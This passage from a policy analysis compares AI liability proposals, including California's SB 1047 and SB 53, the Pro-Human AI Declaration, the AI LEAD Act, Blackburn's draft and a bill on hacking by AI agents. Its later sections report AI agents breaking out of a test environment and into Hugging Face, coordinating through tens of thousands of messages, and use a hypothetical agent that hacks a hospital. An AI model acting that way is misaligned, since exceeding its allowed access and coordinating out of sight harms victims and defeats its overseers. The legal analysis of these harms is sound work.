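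None of the reasons that news reports cite from the two letters concern training data or lost jobs. But Crimmins reports in *Hollywood calls on Newsom to sign latest California AI bill* that the actor Mark Ruffalo mentioned the threat to jobs in his own post. The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill* reports that the comedian Adam Conover urged Newsom to sign. Conover considered much of the talk about a robot uprising to be marketing, but he thought the billionaires who run the industry were creating real risks.

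The Service Employees International Union (SEIU), which has nearly two million members, also supported the bill, probably more because of concern about who pays. In a separate statement to US senators, the union's Alvin Velazquez argued that liability must fall on those who profit most from AI, so that companies can't leave workers, government and the public with the costs. His argument is close to Weil's about externalities, although Weil wouldn't count wages lost to lawful competition as a cost the developer should repay.

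Creators who wanted disclosure of training data mostly asked for it separately. On the day the Hollywood letter came out, SAG-AFTRA joined a different group in urging Newsom to sign AB 2013, the bill on training-data summaries, according to the Transparency Coalition (2024). Tim Friedlander, president of the National Association of Voice Actors, came closest to combining the two causes. He and a researcher at an AI policy centre asked Newsom to sign both bills, arguing that together the bills would make AI companies more transparent and accountable.

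Newsom signed AB 2013 and the replica bills but vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. Some of the celebrities suspected that he had made a show of signing the replica bills so that people would think he had dealt with AI. Performers had already got what they wanted for themselves when they wrote the Hollywood letter, which is fairly good evidence that they cared about the safety bill for its own sake. The split outcome also shows how easily a governor can meet one group's demands and refuse another's when they are in separate bills.

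The sponsors of SB 1047, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, list more than 180 artists, the unions of food workers and ironworkers, and California's labour federation among its supporters in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill singled out large, expensive models when smaller ones used in risky settings might be just as dangerous.

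### What SB 53 kept

After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts to recommend a policy. Wiener based SB 53 on their report, and Newsom signed the bill in September 2025. It keeps the idea that developers should plan for catastrophes but drops the duty to take reasonable care to prevent them.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
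| Developers with the fullest duties | Those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing | Those that use more than 10²⁶ operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Scale of harm | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage |
| Outside audit | Every year | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
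| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of the cost of training computing, then 30% | $1 million for each violation |

For the model that used $500 million of computing, SB 53's maximum penalty for a first violation is one-fiftieth of what it would have been under SB 1047. Legislators cut the SB 53 penalty from $10 million late in the process, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

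According to the committee's analysis, the bill requires developers to explain whether and how they assess catastrophic risks, but sets no standard that the explanation must meet. CalMatters summarised the bill less precisely, as requiring developers to test their models. A developer can comply by publishing a weak framework and following it. But if it publishes a strong framework and ignores it, an accident victim could use the framework in a negligence suit to show what the developer knew it should have done.

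The committee reports support from a large coalition of labour, safety and other civil society groups, as well as Anthropic. Johnson's *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* lists SEIU among the supporters and OpenAI among the opponents. The law also provides for a 14-member body to plan a public computing cluster for AI research, with three seats reserved for labour organisations whose members AI affects. But by 2025 the coalition was supporting disclosure, so its agreement on SB 53 reveals little about what kind of liability its members would accept.

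### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

Unions had more say in the Declaration than SAG-AFTRA had in SB 1047. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) reports that the Declaration's supporters wrote it at several workshops and then met in New Orleans to ratify it. About 90 people attended the meeting, and none knew beforehand who else was coming. The Verge (2026) describes church leaders and conservative academics sitting beside union representatives. It dates the meeting to early January, but the Declaration gives the dates as 26 to 28 January.

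The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) contains 33 principles, of which three deal directly with liability.

| Principle | What it asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No Liability Shield | Those who deploy AI can't use it to escape legal responsibility for their own actions | Whether a statute may protect developers from lawsuits |
| Developer Liability | Developers and deployers are liable for defects, misrepresented capabilities and inadequate safety controls, with deadlines for suing that allow for slow-emerging harm | Whether a careful developer must pay, who can sue, and how developer and deployer divide the damages |
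| Personal Liability | Criminal penalties for executives responsible for prohibited AI aimed at children, or for AI that causes catastrophic harm | Whether the executive must have known about the danger |

The principle on developer liability draws on several bodies of law. "Defects" is a product liability term, most of the attorneys general accuse OpenAI of misrepresentation, and a claim about inadequate safety controls would normally be a negligence claim. The principle doesn't specify negligence or strict liability, so Weil and a supporter of negligence could both sign the Declaration.

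The Declaration's principle on liability shields is narrower than its title. It resembles California's AB 316, which stops companies from blaming their AI, and doesn't mention shields like the one in Illinois's SB 3444. Another principle opposes exempting AI companies from "regulatory oversight", but a company can be regulated and still be immune from victims' lawsuits. Fathom, which sponsored SB 813 when that bill offered certified developers immunity, signed the Declaration.

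Criminal penalties could deter some people whom damages can't. The chief executive of a start-up too poor to pay for a disaster would still fear prison. But prosecutors would have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, which would be hard if nobody understood why the model failed. A conviction alone would not compensate victims. SB 1047 had no criminal penalty for causing a catastrophe, so the Declaration goes further on this point than the bill that Newsom considered too strict.

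### What creators and workers don't get

The Declaration's preamble warns of a "race to replace" people, first as creators and carers and later in most jobs. The principles offer creators less protection than this suggests. They would give people the right to see, correct and delete their personal data, including data in training sets, but they would not require developers to license copyrighted work or pay for it.

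A right to delete personal data would probably help a voice actor more than a novelist. A voice actor's recordings identify him, so he could argue that they are personal data even if a studio owns them. A novelist would have trouble making the same argument about her published novels, because they are about invented people. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would cover both the actor and the novelist.

The texts contain only general statements about displaced workers: that society should share AI's benefits broadly and that decisions about transforming work need democratic support. Neither statement would give the billing clerk a claim against the developer or anyone else.

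### What the signers agreed to

The unions that signed include SAG-AFTRA and the American Federation of Teachers. The AFL-CIO's technology centre, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, also signed. The federation's Workers First Initiative also calls for liability without choosing a standard. The catastrophic-risk groups that signed include the Future of Life Institute, Encode and LASST. Among creators' groups, an association of audiobook narrators signed, but the Authors Guild and the Concept Art Association don't appear on the Future of Life Institute's list of organisations. Ed Newton-Rex signed as an individual. He runs Fairly Trained, a non-profit that certifies AI companies that train with permission.

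Newton-Rex has campaigned for years against training on creators' work without a licence, so his signature means that he was willing to support the Declaration's principles without one on licensing, not that he thinks a declaration on AI should leave licensing out. Signers agree only "with the spirit" of the Declaration's principles.

Project Liberty Institute, a digital-rights non-profit, strongly supports the Declaration's vision but wrote beside its name that some provisions on "liability frameworks" would "need elaboration" before they became policy. This is a fair description of the principles, and the Future of Life Institute elaborated them itself four months later with its two model bills, one of which would impose strict liability for catastrophes. SAG-AFTRA's signature on the Declaration doesn't commit the union to that bill or suggest that it would prefer it to one based on negligence.

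SB 1047 is better evidence of what unions will accept, because it had a standard of care, penalties and an enforcer. SAG-AFTRA and SEIU supported it even though it would have paid their members nothing and let only an official sue. That suggests they don't insist on a private right of action in every AI bill, but they might still insist on one in a bill about voices, wages or workplace injuries, where their own members would be the claimants.

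### The poll

With the Declaration, the Future of Life Institute published an online poll of 1,004 likely US voters, conducted on 19 and 20 February 2026 with a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points. *New Poll* (2026) reports that 72% believe AI companies should bear legal responsibility for harms, while 15% want accountability focused narrowly on negligence and fraud.

The full wording of the questions makes it doubtful that this large majority wanted something stricter than negligence. The questions appear in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026). Voters had to choose between two paragraphs. The first combined responsibility for harm with clear safety standards, real oversight and honest reporting of failures. The second combined a focus on "real negligence and fraud" with safe harbours for developers and oversight that was "light and fast". Neither paragraph fitted a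 voter who was happy with ordinary negligence law but wanted strong oversight and no safe harbours, and such a voter might well have picked the first.

The questions on single principles are easier to interpret. On developer liability, 73% agreed and 11% disagreed, though the pollsters left out the part about deadlines for suing. Slightly more people, 77%, favoured criminal penalties for executives. These questions mentioned no drawbacks, such as higher prices or fewer products, and people tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements when no drawbacks are mentioned.

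The pollsters also showed voters the principles in pairs and asked which they supported more. This was a harder test because voters couldn't approve of everything.

| Principle | Share of pairings in which voters preferred it |
|---|---|
| Control over personal data, including in training sets | 65% |
| Criminal penalties for executives | 60% |
| Legal liability for developers and deployers | 54% |
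| No use of AI as a liability shield | 44% |
| Sharing the benefits of AI broadly | 33% |

Voters seem to care more about punishing executives than about making companies pay damages, although the punishment question also mentioned children and catastrophes. The principle closest to displaced workers' interests, on sharing AI's benefits, ranked near the bottom of the 33.

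## Federal bills that serve more than one group

The signers of the Pro-Human AI Declaration could agree on liability without choosing a standard of fault, but anyone drafting a bill has to choose one and decide which harms count and who can sue. Since 2025, members of Congress have written several bills that could help more than one of the three groups, and the bills differ greatly on these points.

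### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products under federal law, so claimants wouldn't have to argue that software can be a product. It would apply to developers of every size, and it defines an AI system so broadly that a navigation app would probably count. An injured person could sue a developer in federal court on any of four grounds.

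| Ground | What the claimant has to prove, besides causation and harm | Does taking care protect the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The developer designed the system carelessly | Yes |
| Warning | The developer gave careless instructions or warnings about a risk it should have foreseen | Yes |
| Warranty | The system didn't match a statement the developer had made about it | No |
| Dangerous defect | The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when the developer sold or distributed it | No |

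To prove careless design, someone suing over the AI agent that broke into a hospital and wrecked 400 computers would normally have to describe a reasonable alternative, such as a version of the model that stops when it meets a locked system. Weil sees the same difficulty in negligence cases. Under the bill, claimants wouldn't need to describe an alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable", and a jury could infer a defect from an accident of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. Ramakrishnan's proposal for negligence cases is similar.

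The bill is less clear about what a claimant would have to prove for a dangerous defect. The developer would be liable even if it "exercised all possible care", but the bill never defines a defective condition, and it requires proof of an alternative design only for claims of careless design. Read literally, it would let a claimant bring the same complaint as a dangerous-defect claim without proving carelessness or an alternative design. Developers would argue that Congress can't have meant to make the requirement optional. How courts resolve this would determine whether the bill is closer to negligence or to strict liability.

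The bill also covers foreseeable misuse, so a developer could still be liable if a criminal instructed the agent. A developer isn't liable for a dangerous defect if the harm came solely from someone else's substantial modification, provided the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated the change. This exception gives developers of open models less protection, because someone who publishes a model for anyone to modify has probably anticipated many changes.

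The debt-collection firm that used the agent would usually owe nothing. If the developer was in court and able to pay, a judge would have to dismiss the firm from the case unless it had substantially modified or deliberately misused the agent. If the developer was bankrupt or beyond the reach of American courts, the firm could owe whatever the developer would have owed.

This would give deployers a reason to check their suppliers' finances. Suppose a start-up's agent costs a deployer $50,000 less than a rich developer's, and each has a 2% chance of causing a $4 million accident. The deployer can expect to pay nothing for accidents if it buys from the rich developer, but $80,000 if it buys from the start-up, which an accident would bankrupt. The cheaper agent is therefore a bad deal unless the start-up has insurance. The rule would reduce the problem of judgment-proof developers without making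 anyone buy insurance, though it wouldn't help with an accident large enough to bankrupt the deployer as well.

Developers couldn't use contracts or terms of service to waive people's rights under the bill. People would have four years to sue after they discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause, which would help victims who learn late that AI was involved. The bill would cover harm that occurred before it became law, and states could pass stronger protections.

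### What counts as harm

The bill covers property damage, physical injury, mental anguish and "financial or reputational injury" caused by the use of an AI system. Including financial injury is a large change, because negligence law seldom compensates pure economic loss. The customer defrauded by an AI sales agent in Ramakrishnan's example could sue the developer for the lost money.

In the cyberattack, the 400 computers plainly count as property damage, but the hospital may not be able to sue for them. The clause that creates the right to sue gives it to attorneys general, "an individual" and a class of individuals. The hospital could point out that the bill elsewhere defines a claimant as any person, including a corporation, and refers to harm to businesses. But *Mohamad*, the case that would probably keep film studios from using the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, suggests that a hospital isn't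 an individual.

The clerks the hospital sent home for two weeks while it replaced the computers could claim their lost wages as financial injury, although a judge might find the loss too remote. But the hospital itself would have to rely on state law.

A novelist whose books a developer used without a licence would have a weaker case. The bill's definition of design includes "the selection of any data used for training", so she could argue that a developer that chose pirated books had designed its model badly. But the harm has to come from the model's use, and the developer copied her books before anyone used it. If she instead claimed for sales lost to AI-written novels, she would have to show that the choice of data made the model "not reasonably safe", and a court would probably refuse to treat competition as a safety problem. The bill also doesn't change fair use.

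A billing clerk who permanently loses her job also suffers a financial injury. But she has no claim if the AI agent that replaced her works properly, because the agent isn't defective and the developer wasn't careless.

The bill would help workers more when AI fails. If faulty software flags a warehouse worker for theft and his employer fires him, he could sue the developer for his lost pay and damaged reputation. A job applicant rejected because of a programming error in screening software could also sue, without having to prove discrimination.

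Unions might have supported the bill for this reason, but none was among its first 12 endorsers. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* lists Encode, the Transparency Coalition, a trade association of plaintiffs' lawyers, and several children's safety groups. The Transparency Coalition had supported California's AB 2013 on training data, and another endorser, Bria AI, makes image generators trained on licensed pictures. Neither the Authors Guild nor any other creators' organisation is on the list.

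The sponsors presented the bill mainly as a response to chatbots that harmed teenagers. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, Durbin said the two parties had "struck a remarkable bipartisan note in protecting children online". The Center for Humane Technology's *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* supported the bill and cited Senate testimony from parents whose children had died. The bill's broad text is therefore weak evidence of which possible uses its supporters had in mind.

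BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, lists five sponsors for the bill and no action since the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced.

### The European rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes AI developers liable for defects no matter how careful they were. A court can order a developer to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the developer refuses. The AI LEAD Act doesn't include this power.

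The directive covers fewer harms, however. People can claim for death, bodily injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data that they don't use exclusively for work. They can't claim for pure economic loss, and companies can't claim at all. The hospital, the novelist and the clerk would all get nothing, though a patient could claim if the attack injured her by disabling a machine.

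A second directive might have helped more workers. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims under national law. It would have let judges order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems, including hiring software, and in some cases presume that a defendant's carelessness had caused what the system did. A job applicant rejected by a biased program could have used these rules. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so applicants still depend on each country's own rules of proof.

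### Blackburn's draft

Senator Marsha Blackburn released a discussion draft of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act in March 2026, the fullest attempt so far to put the three groups' concerns into one federal text. The draft, *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence*, has 17 titles and borrows many of them from other bills, including the NO FAKES Act and the TRAIN Act. It would also repeal Section 230, the law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post.

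| Part of the draft | What it would do | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Product liability | Make developers liable on the AI LEAD Act's four grounds | Individuals, classes and attorneys general |
| Duty of care | Require chatbot developers to take reasonable care to protect users | The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general |
| Catastrophic risk | Put the largest models through an Energy Department testing programme | The federal government |
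| Copyright | Rule out fair use as a defence for unauthorised training | Copyright owners |
| Jobs | Make companies report AI-related layoffs every quarter | The labor secretary or anyone else |

The product liability title repeats the AI LEAD Act almost word for word, but favours developers by omitting two clauses. One lets states pass stronger protections, and the other covers harm from before the law existed. The whole draft would take effect 180 days after enactment, so a family whose child had already died would probably have to sue under state law.

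The duty of care protects only a chatbot's users, so it wouldn't help the hospital, which never used the agent. Users couldn't sue for a breach, but the Federal Trade Commission would have to write rules on minimum safeguards, and these could help users indirectly. Under the product liability title, a system that breaks a safety regulation counts as defective for the risks the regulation addresses. A parent could therefore show that a chatbot lacked a required safeguard, without having to argue about what a reasonable design would have been.

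### Catastrophic risk and jobs

The testing programme would apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer would have to take part and, on request, give the Energy Department its code, training data and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). A developer that refused couldn't deploy the system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. According to *Proposed AI and cybersecurity legislation* (2025), Hawley had introduced the programme as a separate bill in September 2025, with Blumenthal and Blackburn as cosponsors.

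A developer that took part in the tests could release its model even after learning that it was likely to escape control, because the draft bans deployment only by developers that don't cooperate. The department would have to give Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and suggest ways to manage superintelligence, including nationalisation.

The tests could still affect liability. Developers would receive a formal report on the risks testers found, and a developer that ignored its report would have trouble arguing that it couldn't have foreseen an accident. But the testing would be classified, so the hospital's lawyers might never see the report.

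The programme would also collect data on incidents including loss of control, attacks on infrastructure and "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". Energy Department officials would therefore have to estimate whether a new model might damage the labour market as well as whether terrorists could use it as a weapon. The draft treats mass displacement as a danger of advanced AI, as many unions do, but it would only require the department to study the problem. Its definition of losing control is too broad to be very useful, because it includes any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction". That would cover a chatbot that answered in French after its operator had told it to use English.

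Workers would get better information from the title on jobs. Listed companies, federal agencies and some large private companies would have to report how many people they laid off, and how many vacant jobs they left unfilled, at least partly because of AI. They would also have to count freelancers whose contracts they cancelled or didn't renew, so voice actors could appear in the figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics would publish the data.

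A company that failed to report could owe up to $1 million for each violation. The labor secretary "or any other person" could sue for the penalty, so a union could enforce the rule when the government didn't. A federal court might, however, require the union to show a concrete injury. The money would go to the Treasury, not to displaced workers. An employer could also keep a displaced billing clerk out of its count of displaced workers by attributing her dismissal to a reorganisation.

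### The rule on training

The copyright title would give creators much more. It would amend the Copyright Act so that copying or processing works without permission to train AI "shall not constitute fair use". Developers could no longer rely on *Bartz* to train on second-hand books without the copyright owners' permission.

The novelist would still have to meet copyright's registration rules and prove copying, but the draft includes the TRAIN Act's subpoenas, which would help her prove it. Another title would require companies to get the owner's consent before training on work that carries digital provenance information, such as a tag recording who took a photograph. The owner could sue for compensation and legal costs.

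The draft would also make it risky to build a new model from an older one's answers, a technique called distillation. A court would treat the new model as containing the copyrighted works behind the older one unless the developer proved otherwise by clear and convincing evidence. A small company might be unable to prove this because it has no access to the older model's training data.

Unlike the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the draft would still let only copyright owners sue over training. That suits studios and record labels, but a screenwriter whose studio owns the script would gain nothing from the draft's change to fair use.

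### Preemption

The general preemption clause protects state law, even though the draft's full name refers to eliminating "Regulatory Interstate Chaos". Nothing in the Act would override "any generally applicable law, such as a body of common law". The hospital could still sue for negligence in a state court, and judges could still extend strict liability to AI.

AI-specific state statutes would be less secure. The product liability title overrides state laws that conflict with it. Because the title requires a defect, a developer could argue that a state can't make it pay for an accident when its product had none. A new version of the Rhode Island bill, which would have held some careful developers liable for what their systems did, might face this challenge. The AI LEAD Act would have avoided the challenge by expressly allowing stronger state laws. Blackburn kept similar protection for state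 laws in the title on children's use of chatbots, so she may have deliberately left it out of the liability title.

### What the supporters praised

Senator Marsha Blackburn's office named 23 supporters of her AI bill in *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (April 2026). Ten of them represent creators or rights holders, including the Authors Guild, the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) and the Motion Picture Association. Four work mainly on the risks of advanced AI: Encode, the Alliance for Secure AI, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the AI Policy Network. Most of the others campaign for children's safety or conservative causes.

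Safety groups and rights holders seldom support the same text on liability, and their statements on this one concern different parts of it. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Network praised the tests for loss of control, and Sunny Gandhi of Encode praised Blackburn's attention to national security. None of the four safety groups mentioned copyright. David Israelite, head of the music publishers' association, welcomed protection from "fake fair use arguments", and the RIAA also praised the rules on training. The RIAA exaggerated when it said courts had already made clear that such protection was required, since the developers in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* had both won on training.

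CreativeFuture, which represents people and companies in film and television, came closest to supporting the other side's cause when its chief executive praised both the protection for creators and "accountability for the foreseeable harms" of AI. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, was the only supporter to mention both copyrighted material and threatened jobs.

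Almost nobody mentioned the product liability title. Donna Rice Hughes, who runs the children's safety group Enough Is Enough, was the only supporter to praise private individuals' right to sue developers for harm. Rights holders may have paid the title little attention because they already have copyright claims. Safety groups' silence is more surprising, because Encode had endorsed the AI LEAD Act six months earlier.

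Some of the support was also cautious. The Alliance for Secure AI called the safety provisions "a strong starting point" for negotiation, and the Motion Picture Association thanked Blackburn without endorsing any particular provision.

The list names no union. The draft includes the NO FAKES Act, which the AFL-CIO and SAG-AFTRA both support, and its reports on layoffs address one of labour's main complaints. Unions may have disliked a bill named after President Trump or worried about state laws, or nobody may have asked them. The list was published to promote the draft and ends with "and more", so their absence doesn't prove that they opposed it.

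Americans for Responsible Innovation backed Blackburn's draft in April and in June attacked the Great American AI Act's three-year ban on state laws. The positions are consistent because the draft contains no general ban on state AI laws.

### The case against the draft

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours technological development, sets out the main objections to the bill in *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026). It criticises both the provisions that safety groups liked and those that rights holders liked.

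On safety, it argues that the testing programme would duplicate a federal centre that already evaluates models with developers' cooperation, and that the draft gives the Energy Department 90 days and no new money to set the programme up. It also argues that handing over model weights would be dangerous. Hackers broke into the department's systems 159 times between 2010 and 2014, and in 2025 they reached a plant that makes parts for nuclear weapons. This is a serious objection, because anyone who stole the weights of a dangerous model could run it without safeguards. The department could reduce the danger by testing models on the developers' own computers, which the draft appears to allow.

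The foundation objects that the draft's copyright provisions contradict the White House, which wants courts to decide whether training is fair use. The foundation also worries about a clause that makes AI output infringing if it "derives from" a copyrighted work, whereas courts normally ask whether two works are substantially similar. Everything a model writes derives in some sense from its training data, so the foundation argues that the clause would make virtually every major model illegal. A judge might read the phrase more narrowly, to mean derivative works such as translations and sequels, which copyright already covers. But the draft doesn't define the phrase, and developers could face years of lawsuits before the courts settled the question.

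The foundation's objection to the liability title is weaker. The foundation calls a federal product liability claim a departure from American legal tradition and cites *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* (1938), in which the Supreme Court held that there is no general federal common law. *Erie* limits the law that federal judges can make, but Congress can still create a claim by statute, as it did for injured railway workers in 1908. The foundation does support one part of the title, which would require foreign developers to name an agent in the United States to receive legal papers. Without one, serving a lawsuit on a Chinese developer can take a long time.

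These objections also show how combining causes can lose a bill support. A senator who likes the safety tests but thinks training is fair use would have to accept or reject the tests and the training rule together. In late April, the text had no bill number and Blackburn's office was still calling it a discussion draft. The White House package she worked on in June was much smaller and left out the product liability title, the rule on training and the safety tests.

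### The bill on hacking by AI agents

OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had broken into Hugging Face shifted Congress's attention to victims who had never used an AI product. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a follow-up investigation by the evaluator METR found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files to coordinate the attack. On 30 September 2026, Hawley chaired a Senate hearing on such attacks, where senators and witnesses discussed how to hold developers liable (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*).

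The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal statute against hacking, makes breaking into a computer a crime and lets victims, including companies, sue for their losses. It is the obvious law to use here, but it mostly covers people who intend to break in. The debt-collection firm only asked its agent for billing records, and OpenAI wanted its agents to stay inside the test environment. Victims also can't sue under the statute for the negligent design of software. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) finds no clear-cut answer under existing law.

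Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill to change this. The Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, reports that their AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the hacking statute and set different standards for the two kinds of company:

- An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
- A developer would be liable if it failed to use reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent was able to hack.

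Both would face criminal as well as civil liability, and state attorneys general could bring cases alongside the federal government.

The hospital would probably have a good claim against the developer. Since the Hugging Face attack, any leading developer would find it hard to argue that it didn't know its agents could hack. The case would depend on whether the developer's safeguards were reasonable, as in negligence. The debt-collection firm would owe nothing unless it knew what the agent was likely to do. Hugging Face would also have a better claim under this bill than under the AI LEAD Act, because the developer's duty under this bill doesn't depend on selling or distributing a product.

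The criminal part is more unusual, because a developer could commit a crime without intending harm or noticing the danger. Congress has occasionally made carelessness a crime, for example in the Clean Water Act's rules on pollution, but judges tend to read such offences narrowly. Murphy said executives could face prison. That prospect might discourage developers from testing their models for hacking ability, since a test that finds it proves they knew. The words "should have known" are meant to remove the advantage of not testing, and a jury could treat a failure to test as carelessness in itself.

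Hawley's stance puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The disagreement is mostly about whether to write new law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, but experts doubt that existing law covers rogue agents. If they are right, many victims would get no compensation unless the law changes. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) expects conflicts over who would have to pay.

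The bill does little for creators or unions. It might help a publisher if an AI agent used stolen passwords to get past a paywall and collect articles for training. But copying public pages probably wouldn't count as hacking, and neither would replacing a worker with AI. The witnesses 葉 describes were AI safety researchers, a law professor and a security company executive, and unions and creators would have had little reason to take part.

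### The CLAIM Act and the next Congress

Representative Lori Trahan, who had co-written the Great American AI Act, released a draft liability bill, the CLAIM Act, on 7 October. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose AI agents harm them. A third party is someone like the hospital, which had no contract with the developer and never chose to use its product.

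A law could make it easier to sue by having courts presume that the developer was careless unless the developer proves otherwise, or by holding the developer strictly liable. Under either rule, the hospital would not have to prove what happened inside the developer's offices. Only strict liability would make a careful developer pay, as Weil wants.

The draft fills a gap in the FRONTIER Act, Trahan's July bill with Obernolte, which would subject large developers to audits but give victims no new claim. If Congress passed both, catastrophic-risk advocates would get checks before an accident and a better chance of compensation after one. Because the draft focuses on harm by AI agents, it offers no obvious benefit to a novelist or a displaced clerk.

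Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, when the pending bills lapse. Durbin is retiring, so the AI LEAD Act will need a new Democratic sponsor. Hawley will still be in the Senate. He has sponsored bills on unlicensed training, dangerous products and hacking by AI agents. In 2025, he and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, also proposed quarterly reports on AI-related layoffs, much like those in Blackburn's draft. Together, Hawley's bills address nearly as many issues as her draft, but because they are separate, each group can support the one it likes without accepting the others.

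Democrats are preparing bills on independent testing of advanced AI, consumer protection and data centres, and may clarify when AI companies are liable for harm, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. The bills would need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. The White House's preference for lawsuits might make a liability bill easier to negotiate than a long list of safety rules. The agenda EconoTimes describes doesn't include copyright or displaced workers.
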